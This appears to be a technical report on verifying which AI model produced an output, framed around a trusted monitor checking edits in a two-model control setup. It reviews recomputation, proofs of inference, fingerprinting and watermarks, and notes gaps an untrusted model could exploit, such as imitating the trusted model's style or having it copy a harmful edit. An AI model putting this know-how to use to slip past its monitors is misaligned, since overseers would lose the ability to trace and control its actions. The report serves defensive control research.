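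The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On a model server, the order depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size), so other people's requests can affect an answer. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and one different token can change everything after it.

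A verifier that works from recorded text avoids that last problem because it always continues from the recorded tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied and the verifier picks a different one from the recorded token, that causes one mismatch, and the rest of the text can still match.

An operator can also remove the variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, describes a server that generates tokens in the usual fast way, replays them in a fixed order and redoes any that could differ between runs. Only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra computation, so a company could use this method for its trusted model alone.

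If the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the other side, it can require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect that statistical checks will still be needed when the two sides use different equipment.

### Scoring a mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, measures how large each mismatch is. It is designed for a common sampling method called Gumbel-max, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

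v_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number fixed by the seed. The software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −ln(−ln u). The sampling rule is the same as in Aaronson's watermark, written with logarithms and with a seed in place of the secret key.

The verifier computes the totals itself and subtracts the total of the recorded token from the highest total:

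δ = v_top − v_recorded

If the verifier would have chosen the recorded token, δ is 0. Take the three candidates from the payment edit again, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 and the same random draws as in the watermark example:

| Token | Score ℓ | Random number g | Total v | δ if this token is in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | −0.51 | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| raise | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
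| pass | −2.30 | 1.03 | −1.27 | 1.57 |

The most probable token is "return", but with this seed the trusted model should have written "raise". If the record has "return", the gap is 0.44. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with matching hardware, only about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. When the model was quantized to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, about one token in 100 had a gap above 1.04. A gap of 0.44 is evidence against the record, but a single token is rarely enough to decide.

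The verifier calibrates the test by scoring text from setups it knows to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens for each setup. They capped extreme scores, averaged the scores over batches of tokens, then set the detector on half the data and tested it on the other half.

In most honest setups, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 4-bit quantization, 92 to 93% matched, so the detector needs many tokens to distinguish it from an honest setup. On Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models, the AUROC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. If the detector could wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure was 0.977, rising to 1.000 with 1,000 tokens. Each batch contained tokens selected at random from many answers, so results could differ for 300 consecutive tokens from a single edit.

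A test with the wrong seed is closer to the payment case. Only the random draws differ, so the text resembles the output of an impostor with exactly the trusted model's token probabilities. Because much of the text was predictable, 76 to 85% of the tokens still matched. Even so, the AUROC on Qwen3-30B was 0.87 with 10 tokens, 0.98 with 30 and 0.9999 with 100. A different model would probably be easier to catch, because its probabilities would differ too, but the controlled tests did not include one.

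Recomputation is also useful for short commands, although it can't prove which model wrote them. If both models would write "git push origin main", the command passes whichever model wrote it. But it passes because the trusted model would have given the same answer to that prompt, which may be nearly as good for a monitor as proof of authorship. If each token independently has a 99% chance of matching, about 4% of the trusted model's own four-token commands would contain a mismatch and go to review. The check also works at temperature 0, where keyed sampling leaves no watermark. Karvonen and colleagues used chat prompts, so an operator would have to measure the match rate on its own commands and code.

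Fixing the seed also limits hidden messages, because it leaves very little freedom in the choice of tokens.

### Mixed hardware and small changes

The test is weaker when honest results vary more. For Qwen3-30B, Karvonen and colleagues combined honest runs from two types of GPU, then tried to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Even with 10,000 tokens, the AUROC was 0.77, and the detector did no better than chance when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. With the same hardware on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

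Software can also cause large differences when no one is cheating. One widely used program for running models produced gaps on Qwen3-30B about as large as those from compressing the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main results and say that users must decide which differences to accept. A company that runs its own models can avoid much of this variation by using one type of GPU and one program for both serving and checking.

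Cross-entropy is a simpler check that needs no seed. It measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of the 4-bit Llama model to 0.89, its average cross-entropy matched the honest model's, and the test performed near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the change. A monitor that relied on cross-entropy could accept any edit that is probable under the trusted model, regardless of its source.

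Averaging is a bigger problem for code. Suppose somebody changes "<" to ">" in a genuine 300-token edit. If the trusted model was almost certain of "<", its sampling settings may rule out ">" altogether, in which case the changed token gets the maximum score, which is set by a cap. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile, about 0.12 for Llama, generally works well for detecting quantization. With that cap, the change raises the edit's average score by only 0.0004.

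For rare errors they recommend a much higher cap, about 4.3 for Llama. One token at that cap would raise the average of a 300-token edit by only 0.014, so a monitor should probably check the largest gap in each edit as well as the average. This would send some honest edits to review. With the settings used in the Llama tests, the verifier ruled out about one honest token in 2,500. If such tokens occur independently, about 11% of honest 300-token edits would contain at least one and be rejected under a rule that allowed none.

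### Comparing internal values

Two slightly different models usually choose the same token, so tokens contain limited information about the computation behind them. A model's activations, the internal values it computes to produce each token, contain much more.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of the model's last layer. For every 32 tokens of output, the serving software records the 128 largest values and their positions. It keeps only the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. It encodes them as a polynomial, so the record takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for all the values. The verifier runs the text through the model, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the record.

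Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much. At most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different GPUs or with different software, while at least 125 differed with another model. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, although Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be harder to detect.

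Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a random projection, which turns thousands of values into a much shorter list while roughly preserving distances. The server and the verifier generate the same projection from a shared random seed. The server sends its list, and the verifier computes its own and measures the distance between the two. Using only two tokens, this method detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B with an AUROC of 0.9997. It matched TOPLOC's accuracy while sending 25 to 75% less data.

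Neither method checks how the server chose the tokens, so a dishonest provider could run any text through the approved model and record matching activations, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. In their tests, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed, even with 16 tokens, when at most 1% of honest batches could be wrongly flagged. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider could write the text with a cheap model and use the expensive one only to make the records.

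This gap matters more in a two-model system than for a customer worried about compressed weights, because the trusted model computes genuine activations for every untrusted edit it reads. A monitor that used activations would also need to check the sampling, a combination Karvonen and colleagues recommend for critical uses.

### Proofs that don't require the weights

All of these checks require the verifier to have the weights, but a cryptographic proof of inference does not. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them so that the provider can't substitute others later. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. Unlike hardware attestation, such a proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker.

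One pass through a model can cover a whole finished text, so proving a long output is more practical than it seemed until recently. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM's public code on a 2,048-token input, which took 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers.

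Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Across three models, Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents. Anyone can check the proof for Qwen2.5-32B in 19 seconds on one processor core, but the proof is 134.8 MiB. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems, using their authors' own figures.

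Sable proves the sampling as well as the computation of the scores, so it supports the claim that the text is the model's own answer to the prompt. But it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a provider with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

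By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser test than requiring each to be the top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling. A monitor using it would therefore have better evidence about the weights than about whether the trusted model chose the text.

Both systems also change the model slightly. The proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model to integer arithmetic. On ordinary English text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An operator would have to serve the integer version and judge whether that version, not just the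 original, counts as trusted.

A company that has both models' weights can rerun the trusted model to check an output, which takes far less compute than proving that the model produced it. Proofs make more sense if the company rents the trusted model from a provider that won't share the weights.

### Checking a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, describes a cheaper alternative that gives up exact correctness. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes its value from units in the layer before. The method works as follows:

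1. The server runs the model and commits to the value of every unit. It uses a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal any single value later and prove that the value hasn't changed.
2. The client picks a random unit in the output layer.
3. The server reveals that unit's value and the values that feed into it. The client recomputes the unit from these values and the correct weights.
4. The client picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

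Checking single units at random, the first method tried, often failed because two models' values differed mainly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would pass even for the wrong model. Following a path back to the input ties the output to the actual prompt.

This reduces the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every model that behaved very differently from the right one, and several attempts to construct false values failed. The formal guarantee covers only substituted models that behave substantially differently, so a slightly altered model could pass. The revealed values also leak information about the weights. A monitor would have to check separately that the text is the one the seed selects from the model's output.

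### What to record, and who needs the weights

The methods need different things from the operator:

| Method | Verifier needs the weights | Extra data from the server | Checks random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | yes | none beyond the log | yes |
| Activation-DiFR | yes | a short list of values for some or all tokens | no |
| TOPLOC | yes | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | no |
| Sable | no | a proof of 106 to 477 MiB | yes |
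| FlashProve | no | a proof of about 18.8 MB | no |

Token-DiFR requires a log of the full prompt, the output tokens, the seed and the sampling settings, and the verifier needs a copy of the sampling code. Karvonen and colleagues say an operator can then check any logged request later. At temperature 0 the verifier doesn't need a seed, so customers can already test companies that serve open models. When they tested five such services for Llama 3.1 8B, two of those with high scores were using an older prompt format. Their weights may have been correct, so a monitor needs the prompt exactly as the model received it, including any text the serving software added.

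The log should also contain the output before any formatting tool changed it. If a small model drafts the tokens, the server must record which ones the large model accepted and which it replaced. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a check for this case but did not test it.

Whoever chooses the seed can influence the output to some extent, because different seeds give different answers. Solberg's proof therefore uses a seed that the server did not choose. In a two-model system, the monitor could set the seed and hide it from the untrusted model. This would not help if the untrusted model wrote part of the prompt, since a faithful rerun would reproduce any harmful edit that the trusted model copied from the prompt.

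*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how inspectors could check an operator's log. The proposal is for rival states that want to check each other's data centres without seeing their secrets. Devices on the network cables compute hashes of all the traffic and sign them. The inspectors receive only the signed hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, which rerun the work and release only the verdict.

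The signed hashes prevent the owner from rewriting the log after learning which parts the inspectors will check. Missing data, or data that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failure. If the data is intact but the rerun gives a different result, the mismatch leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault.

Cankaya wants the rerun to match the original bit for bit, so the owner must also record the hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among processors, and the batch size at every step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and it can be recorded as a single number. Cankaya has built a program that reproduces the original rounding for a small model, but has not yet optimised it for speed.

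Under the proposal, machines that the inspectors don't fully trust receive the inputs for a rerun but not the claimed output, so they can't simply return the expected answer. A monitor could also withhold the claimed output if it suspected that the untrusted model might control the machine used for checking.

Random checks keep the cost down. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

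1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 random checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of records, however many records there are. This is enough to catch a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but an untrusted model might need only one harmful edit. If that edit is one of 10,000, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. A monitor that depends on recomputation would therefore have to recompute every edit attributed to the trusted model before it takes effect.

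## Experiments that identify a model from its outputs

Recomputation needs a good log and usually the model's weights. Fingerprinting may work without either, because models have characteristic wording that a test can compare with samples of their earlier output.

Most fingerprints are natural, meaning they arise unintentionally from a model's training and design. An owner can also plant one, usually by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

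In most experiments, an auditor tests a whole service by sending it many questions and working out which model is answering. This would help a company that rents its trusted model and wants to know whether the provider is running it. It would not show which model wrote the payment edit, because both models may be running as they should. The monitor needs a test that works on a single output to find that out.

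### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing random numbers. When prompted 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such biases to fingerprint 165 models.

The test has ten tasks, such as flipping a coin or naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city. Bruckner put each task to the models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. Each reply could have at most 16 tokens. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

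A model's fingerprint is its distribution of answers to each question. To compare two distributions P and Q, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here H is entropy in bits. If one model always says 42 and another always says 47, the divergence is 1. If the second model says 42 half the time, the divergence falls to about 0.31. The divergence averaged over all the questions was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers, compared with 0.46 between different models.

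An auditor accepts a claimed identity if the divergence from a trusted reference is below some threshold. With all 40 questions, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With 16 questions, each asked 15 times (240 requests), both error rates were 9.5%. With one question, both were 23.3%. Most of the impostors came from other model families, so the test would probably make more mistakes if the trusted and untrusted models were closely related.

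Bruckner distinguishes three grades of adversary:

1. An oblivious provider substitutes another model without looking at the requests.
2. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and sends them to the real model.
3. An emulating provider reproduces the real model's answers to any simple question.

The measurements cover only the first. Bruckner argues that auditors can counter the second by continuing to reword the questions, but leaves a test of this to future work. Bruckner's response to the third is that such a complete imitation would be nearly the same as running the real model. This argument is reasonable for a provider trying to save money, but less convincing for an untrusted model, which would only have to imitate the trusted one in the outputs that the monitor checks.

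Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, gets more out of fewer answers. The study used 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", and 94 models. It scores each model m by adding up, over all the answers received,

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where n is how often m gave this answer before, N is how often it answered the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all the models gave. Suppose N is 6 and V is 20. If one model has said "petrichor" five times and another never has, a new "petrichor" is about 51 times as likely to come from the first.

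Parikh identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers, one to each of 40 questions, and 54.5% of the time from ten answers. Applying the Jensen–Shannon divergence to forty answers identified the right model only 65% of the time. A system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh also checked 96 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a model. Ninety-two matched the advertised model, and at one the provider was selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick.

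These methods are a cheap and accurate way to check a rented model, but they require the auditor to choose the questions. They can't be applied to the payment edit, because it doesn't contain an answer to a test question such as "Name a smell".

### Comparing samples of ordinary text

Other tests use longer answers to ordinary prompts. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the auditor collects answers from the service and from a reference copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets could have the same distribution. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

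MMD = (similarity within set A) + (similarity within set B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

Similarity here is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sets match at 7. The MMD, before any scaling, is 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. If both sets came from the same model, the MMD would be close to zero.

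Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each, or 250 answers of up to 50 tokens, from each of the two models being compared. With a threshold that wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, their test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. Complete replacements were easier to detect: among 13 models, the test caught every swap in every trial except between some pairs of Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

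The Rank-based Uniformity Test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the service:

1. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The copy scores every answer by how far down its own ranking of likely tokens the answer's tokens were.
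4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's score ranks among the 100 reference scores.

If the service runs the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to have any rank. With another model, the ranks tend to bunch together.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had a hidden prompt meant to disable its safety training. When the substitute was compressed to 4 bits, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, while Gao and colleagues' test averaged 0.21 to 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit compression. A provider would struggle to recognise the audit because the prompts look like normal traffic, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knew the method.

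Both tests can also flag differences unrelated to the model. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, so the MMD test flagged it every time. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%. Parikh cites an experiment with added system prompts in which the MMD test wrongly rejected honest models 67% of the time and the rank test did so 53% of the time. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), allows for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on 26 honest endpoints and could detect a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

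*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold access to well-known models, used the MMD test to support its fingerprinting results, but warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is faithful.

A monitor could collect 100 messages labeled as the trusted model's and test them together. This might reveal that the untrusted model was regularly writing under that label, but a single untrusted message among 99 genuine ones would hardly change the result.

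### One text or one program

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes single texts of 90 to 220 words to one of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. The method trains a small add-on to the same language model for each family, so that each version predicts that family's writing well. It then compares how well the versions predict each token of a new text, with a limit on how much any one token can count.

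The method identified the model family correctly 99.7% of the time on familiar subjects and model versions. Accuracy fell to 98.0% on new subjects, 84.3% on new versions and 74.3% when both were new. A company knows which models it runs and could retrain the method after each update, so the 99.7% figure may be the most relevant. However, the method can't distinguish models within a family, so it would give the trusted and untrusted models the same label if both were versions of Claude.

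Results on code are much less consistent. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could sort code samples into 11 model families and human work. The best classifier scored 32.8 out of 100 on a measure that gives each class equal weight (random guessing scored 5.7). It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 7% of those from DeepSeek's. On average, classifiers did even worse on models that were missing from their training data.

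*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports far better results on C programs, with accuracy of up to 97.56% in distinguishing GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o and up to 95.40% among a larger group of models. Choosing between two known models is closer to the monitor's task than sorting 77 models into families. But at 97.56% accuracy, about 240 of every 10,000 untrusted programs would still pass as trusted if the errors were evenly divided. Edits are also often shorter than whole programs and have to match the surrounding code's style.

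That last point could be serious, because models pick up each other's style. Tian had one model begin a conversation and another continue it, then used a classifier to check whether the new reply came from the first model. The classifier correctly flagged 87% of Claude Haiku's replies as not Claude Sonnet's when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% when Haiku took over from Sonnet. For a DeepSeek model taking over from Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 72%. The false-alarm rate was between 6% and 10%.

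The cause seems to be imitation of style, since rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style made the reply more like that model's. When two models work on the same code, the untrusted model may therefore start to write like the trusted one without trying to.

Long conversations also change how a genuine model answers. When Tian applied the MMD test to nine models, using reference answers from new conversations, the test rejected the genuine model in 55 to 100% of trials. Tian's method, LINEUP, avoids this problem by having the genuine model answer the same conversation several times and ranking the suspect reply among those answers. With four replies tested and four reference answers for each, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

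It is much weaker on a single reply. With m reference answers and a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of catching an impostor from one reply is at most

(m + 1)α

With four references and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 25%. Reaching 100% takes 19 references, or 99 if the false-alarm rate is 1%. A company that can run the trusted model that many times would learn more by rerunning it once with the recorded seed, if it has one. LINEUP makes more sense for a rented model.

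A coding agent provides evidence beyond its text. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies the model inside an agent from how it checks its work, recovers from failures and handles tests that contradict the specification. The method requires the agent to complete several special tasks, so it is another test of a service.

### Log-probabilities on an ellipse

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a natural fingerprint that can identify a model from a single token if the model also supplies its log-probabilities. These are the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to every possible next token.

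Near the end of its computation, a model has a vector of d internal numbers. Almost all current models rescale this vector to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere to produce a score for each token. This turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions, and each model has its own. The log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant added to all of them.

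Suppose d is 2 and the last layer stretches the first number by a factor of 3. Every pair of scores (X, Y) from this model must satisfy

(X/3)² + Y² = 1

The pair (2.4, 0.6) satisfies the equation, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The pair (2.4, 0.9) gives 1.45, so it must have come from a different source.

In tests with four open models, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to the other models' ellipses. The check also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 model from the last version saved before it.

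Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to the secret key of a message authentication code. The log-probabilities are the message, and their position on the ellipse is the tag. As with any such code, anyone who can check an output can also make one that passes. Anyone else would first have to work out the ellipse from about d(d + 3)/2 of the model's outputs. At September 2025 prices, collecting that many would have cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

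The attacker would then have to fit an ellipse to the data. The time this takes grows as d⁶, so doubling d makes it 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that this is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee and that a faster method may exist. If the model's weights are public, as a small trusted model's may well be, anyone can calculate the ellipse directly from them.

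The check requires log-probabilities because the text shows only which token was chosen, and many models with different log-probabilities could have produced the same token. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave customers log-probabilities, and only for a few models. A company running its own models can record them itself.

Even then, the ellipse shows only that the model computed each set of log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues note that somebody could combine sets from different answers to support a text the model never wrote. The problem arises more simply in a two-model system. When the trusted model reads an untrusted edit, it computes log-probabilities for every position, and these all lie on its ellipse even though it did not write the edit. Checks on a model's activations have the same limitation.

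### A provider that may cheat

Most fingerprinting research assumes that the model's owner wants the fingerprint to work. *AuthPrint*, by Yao and Juarez, instead considers a provider that gets one image generator certified and may then secretly replace it with a cheaper one. The provider has full access to the certified model and knows how the test works, but doesn't know its secret settings.

Before certification, the verifier secretly chooses some pixel positions, for example 32 of the 196,608 values in a small colour image. It then generates many images with the certified model and trains a neural network to reproduce the values at those positions from the whole image. The network learns the patterns of that model, so it makes larger errors on images from other models. To check a new image, the verifier compares the network's output with the actual values at the chosen positions and accepts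 the image if the average squared error is below a threshold.

Yao and Juarez set their test's threshold to accept 95% of genuine images. For StyleGAN2, a model that generates faces, the test accepted no images from four variants that differed only in their training. The test was less reliable for Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written prompts. It accepted fewer than 5% of images from older versions when every image used the same specific prompt, but more than 80% when the prompts varied.

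In forgery tests, attackers with access to both the genuine and the substitute model fooled two other detectors every time but never fooled AuthPrint. Yao and Juarez expect that an attacker who learned the secret pixels or obtained the network would probably succeed.

AuthPrint is closer to what a monitor needs than the service audits are, because it tests a single output and is designed for use against an adversary. But Yao and Juarez tested it only on image generators, and a coding model's prompts vary at least as much as the prompts that made the test fail on Stable Diffusion.

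### Planted fingerprints

An owner who publishes a model's weights may want to recognise the model on someone else's server. OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", is a proposal for charging people who use such models. The owner trains secret pairs of questions and answers into the model, then puts some of the questions to a service they suspect of using it. If the service gives the secret answers, it is probably running the owner's model or a copy of it.

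A message authentication code can strengthen this evidence. If the owner computes each answer from the question and a secret key, another model is very unlikely to give several of the right answers by chance. The owner also can't easily invent question-answer pairs afterwards to accuse an innocent service.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that these tests require control over the model's input. A planted pair of a secret question and its answer could confirm that the trusted model's server is still running the right model. The pair provides no evidence about who wrote the payment edit, because the edit was not an answer to a secret question.

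### Outputs, access and imitation

| Test | Outputs needed | What the tester needs | Tested against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | about 240 for 9.5% error | trusted reference answers | no |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | about 40 | earlier answers from each model | no |
| Model Equality Testing | about 250 | as many reference answers | no |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | 100 | a local copy of the model | no, only mixtures of models |
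| LINEUP | 4 replies | 16 answers from the real model | yes, detection fell |
| Text attribution (Ko and colleagues) | one text | many labeled texts | only models trained on another's text |
| Ellipse | one token | all its log-probabilities and the ellipse | no, only the cost of forgery |
| AuthPrint | one image | many images from the real model | yes, no forgery passed |

The text tests that work on one output also have the least evidence about deliberate imitation, and the existing evidence suggests that imitation works. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that weaker models trained to imitate others passed four fingerprint tests across three model families. Ko and colleagues found that models trained on another model's text resembled that teacher closely enough to identify it in every case they tried. This resemblance helps trace which model copied which,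 but it also creates a risk for a monitor, because an untrusted model trained on the trusted model's outputs could inherit its fingerprint.

Tian tested LINEUP against substitutes adapted to its scoring method, and detection fell from 90% to 78%. Detection fell less when the substitute was only told to imitate the real model. An untrusted model that controls only what it writes is closer to this second case. However, the substitutes in these tests had to imitate open models with about 30 billion parameters, and a more capable untrusted model might be better at imitation.

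## What deployed text watermarks show

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use keyed sampling to watermark text in commercial products. These watermarks are meant to show that an AI wrote the text, whereas a monitor has to identify which of two AIs wrote it. A company that uses a provider's model through an API can add its own watermark by paying for extra samples, but the text may already carry the provider's watermark.

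### Which models carry a mark

Google was the first to deploy a text watermark. Google DeepMind published its scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, after testing it on part of Gemini's normal traffic. Anthropic, citing that test, says that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. According to Aaronson, all of Gemini's text models now use the watermark. Companies that run their own models can also use the scheme, because Google offers a production-grade version in Hugging Face's Transformers software library.

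OpenAI had a prototype of Aaronson's scheme earlier, but its leadership decided not to deploy it. Aaronson says they mostly worried that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor without a watermark. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had prioritized audiovisual content over text.

Anthropic announced its watermark in a help article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark covers text from the chat apps, the API and the coding agent Claude Code. It also covers text generated through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services for every listed model except Opus 3. Anthropic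 applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex would carry the mark in the EU within weeks, but not elsewhere by default. API customers in any country can switch it on for some models.

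The two 2026 launches are a response to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August. It requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Files that can hold metadata, such as images, generally need both a watermark and a signed record. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules. The law exempts AI that merely assists a writer, although Puccetti (2026) notes in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*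 that the law doesn't define assistance.

A signatory therefore doesn't have to watermark a four-word command, which could hardly carry a watermark anyway. A monitor could expect a provider's watermark only in prose and longer edits.

### What the companies say a mark can't show

Anthropic says its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. A positive result can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The mark also appears in Claude's translations of other people's work, and it is weak in short passages and code. Someone may also have changed the text after Claude produced it, or combined it with other material.

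These limits matter less to a reader who wants to know whether an article involved AI. But if the trusted model reworded a harmful edit, the watermark would not help the monitor identify who introduced the harmful part.

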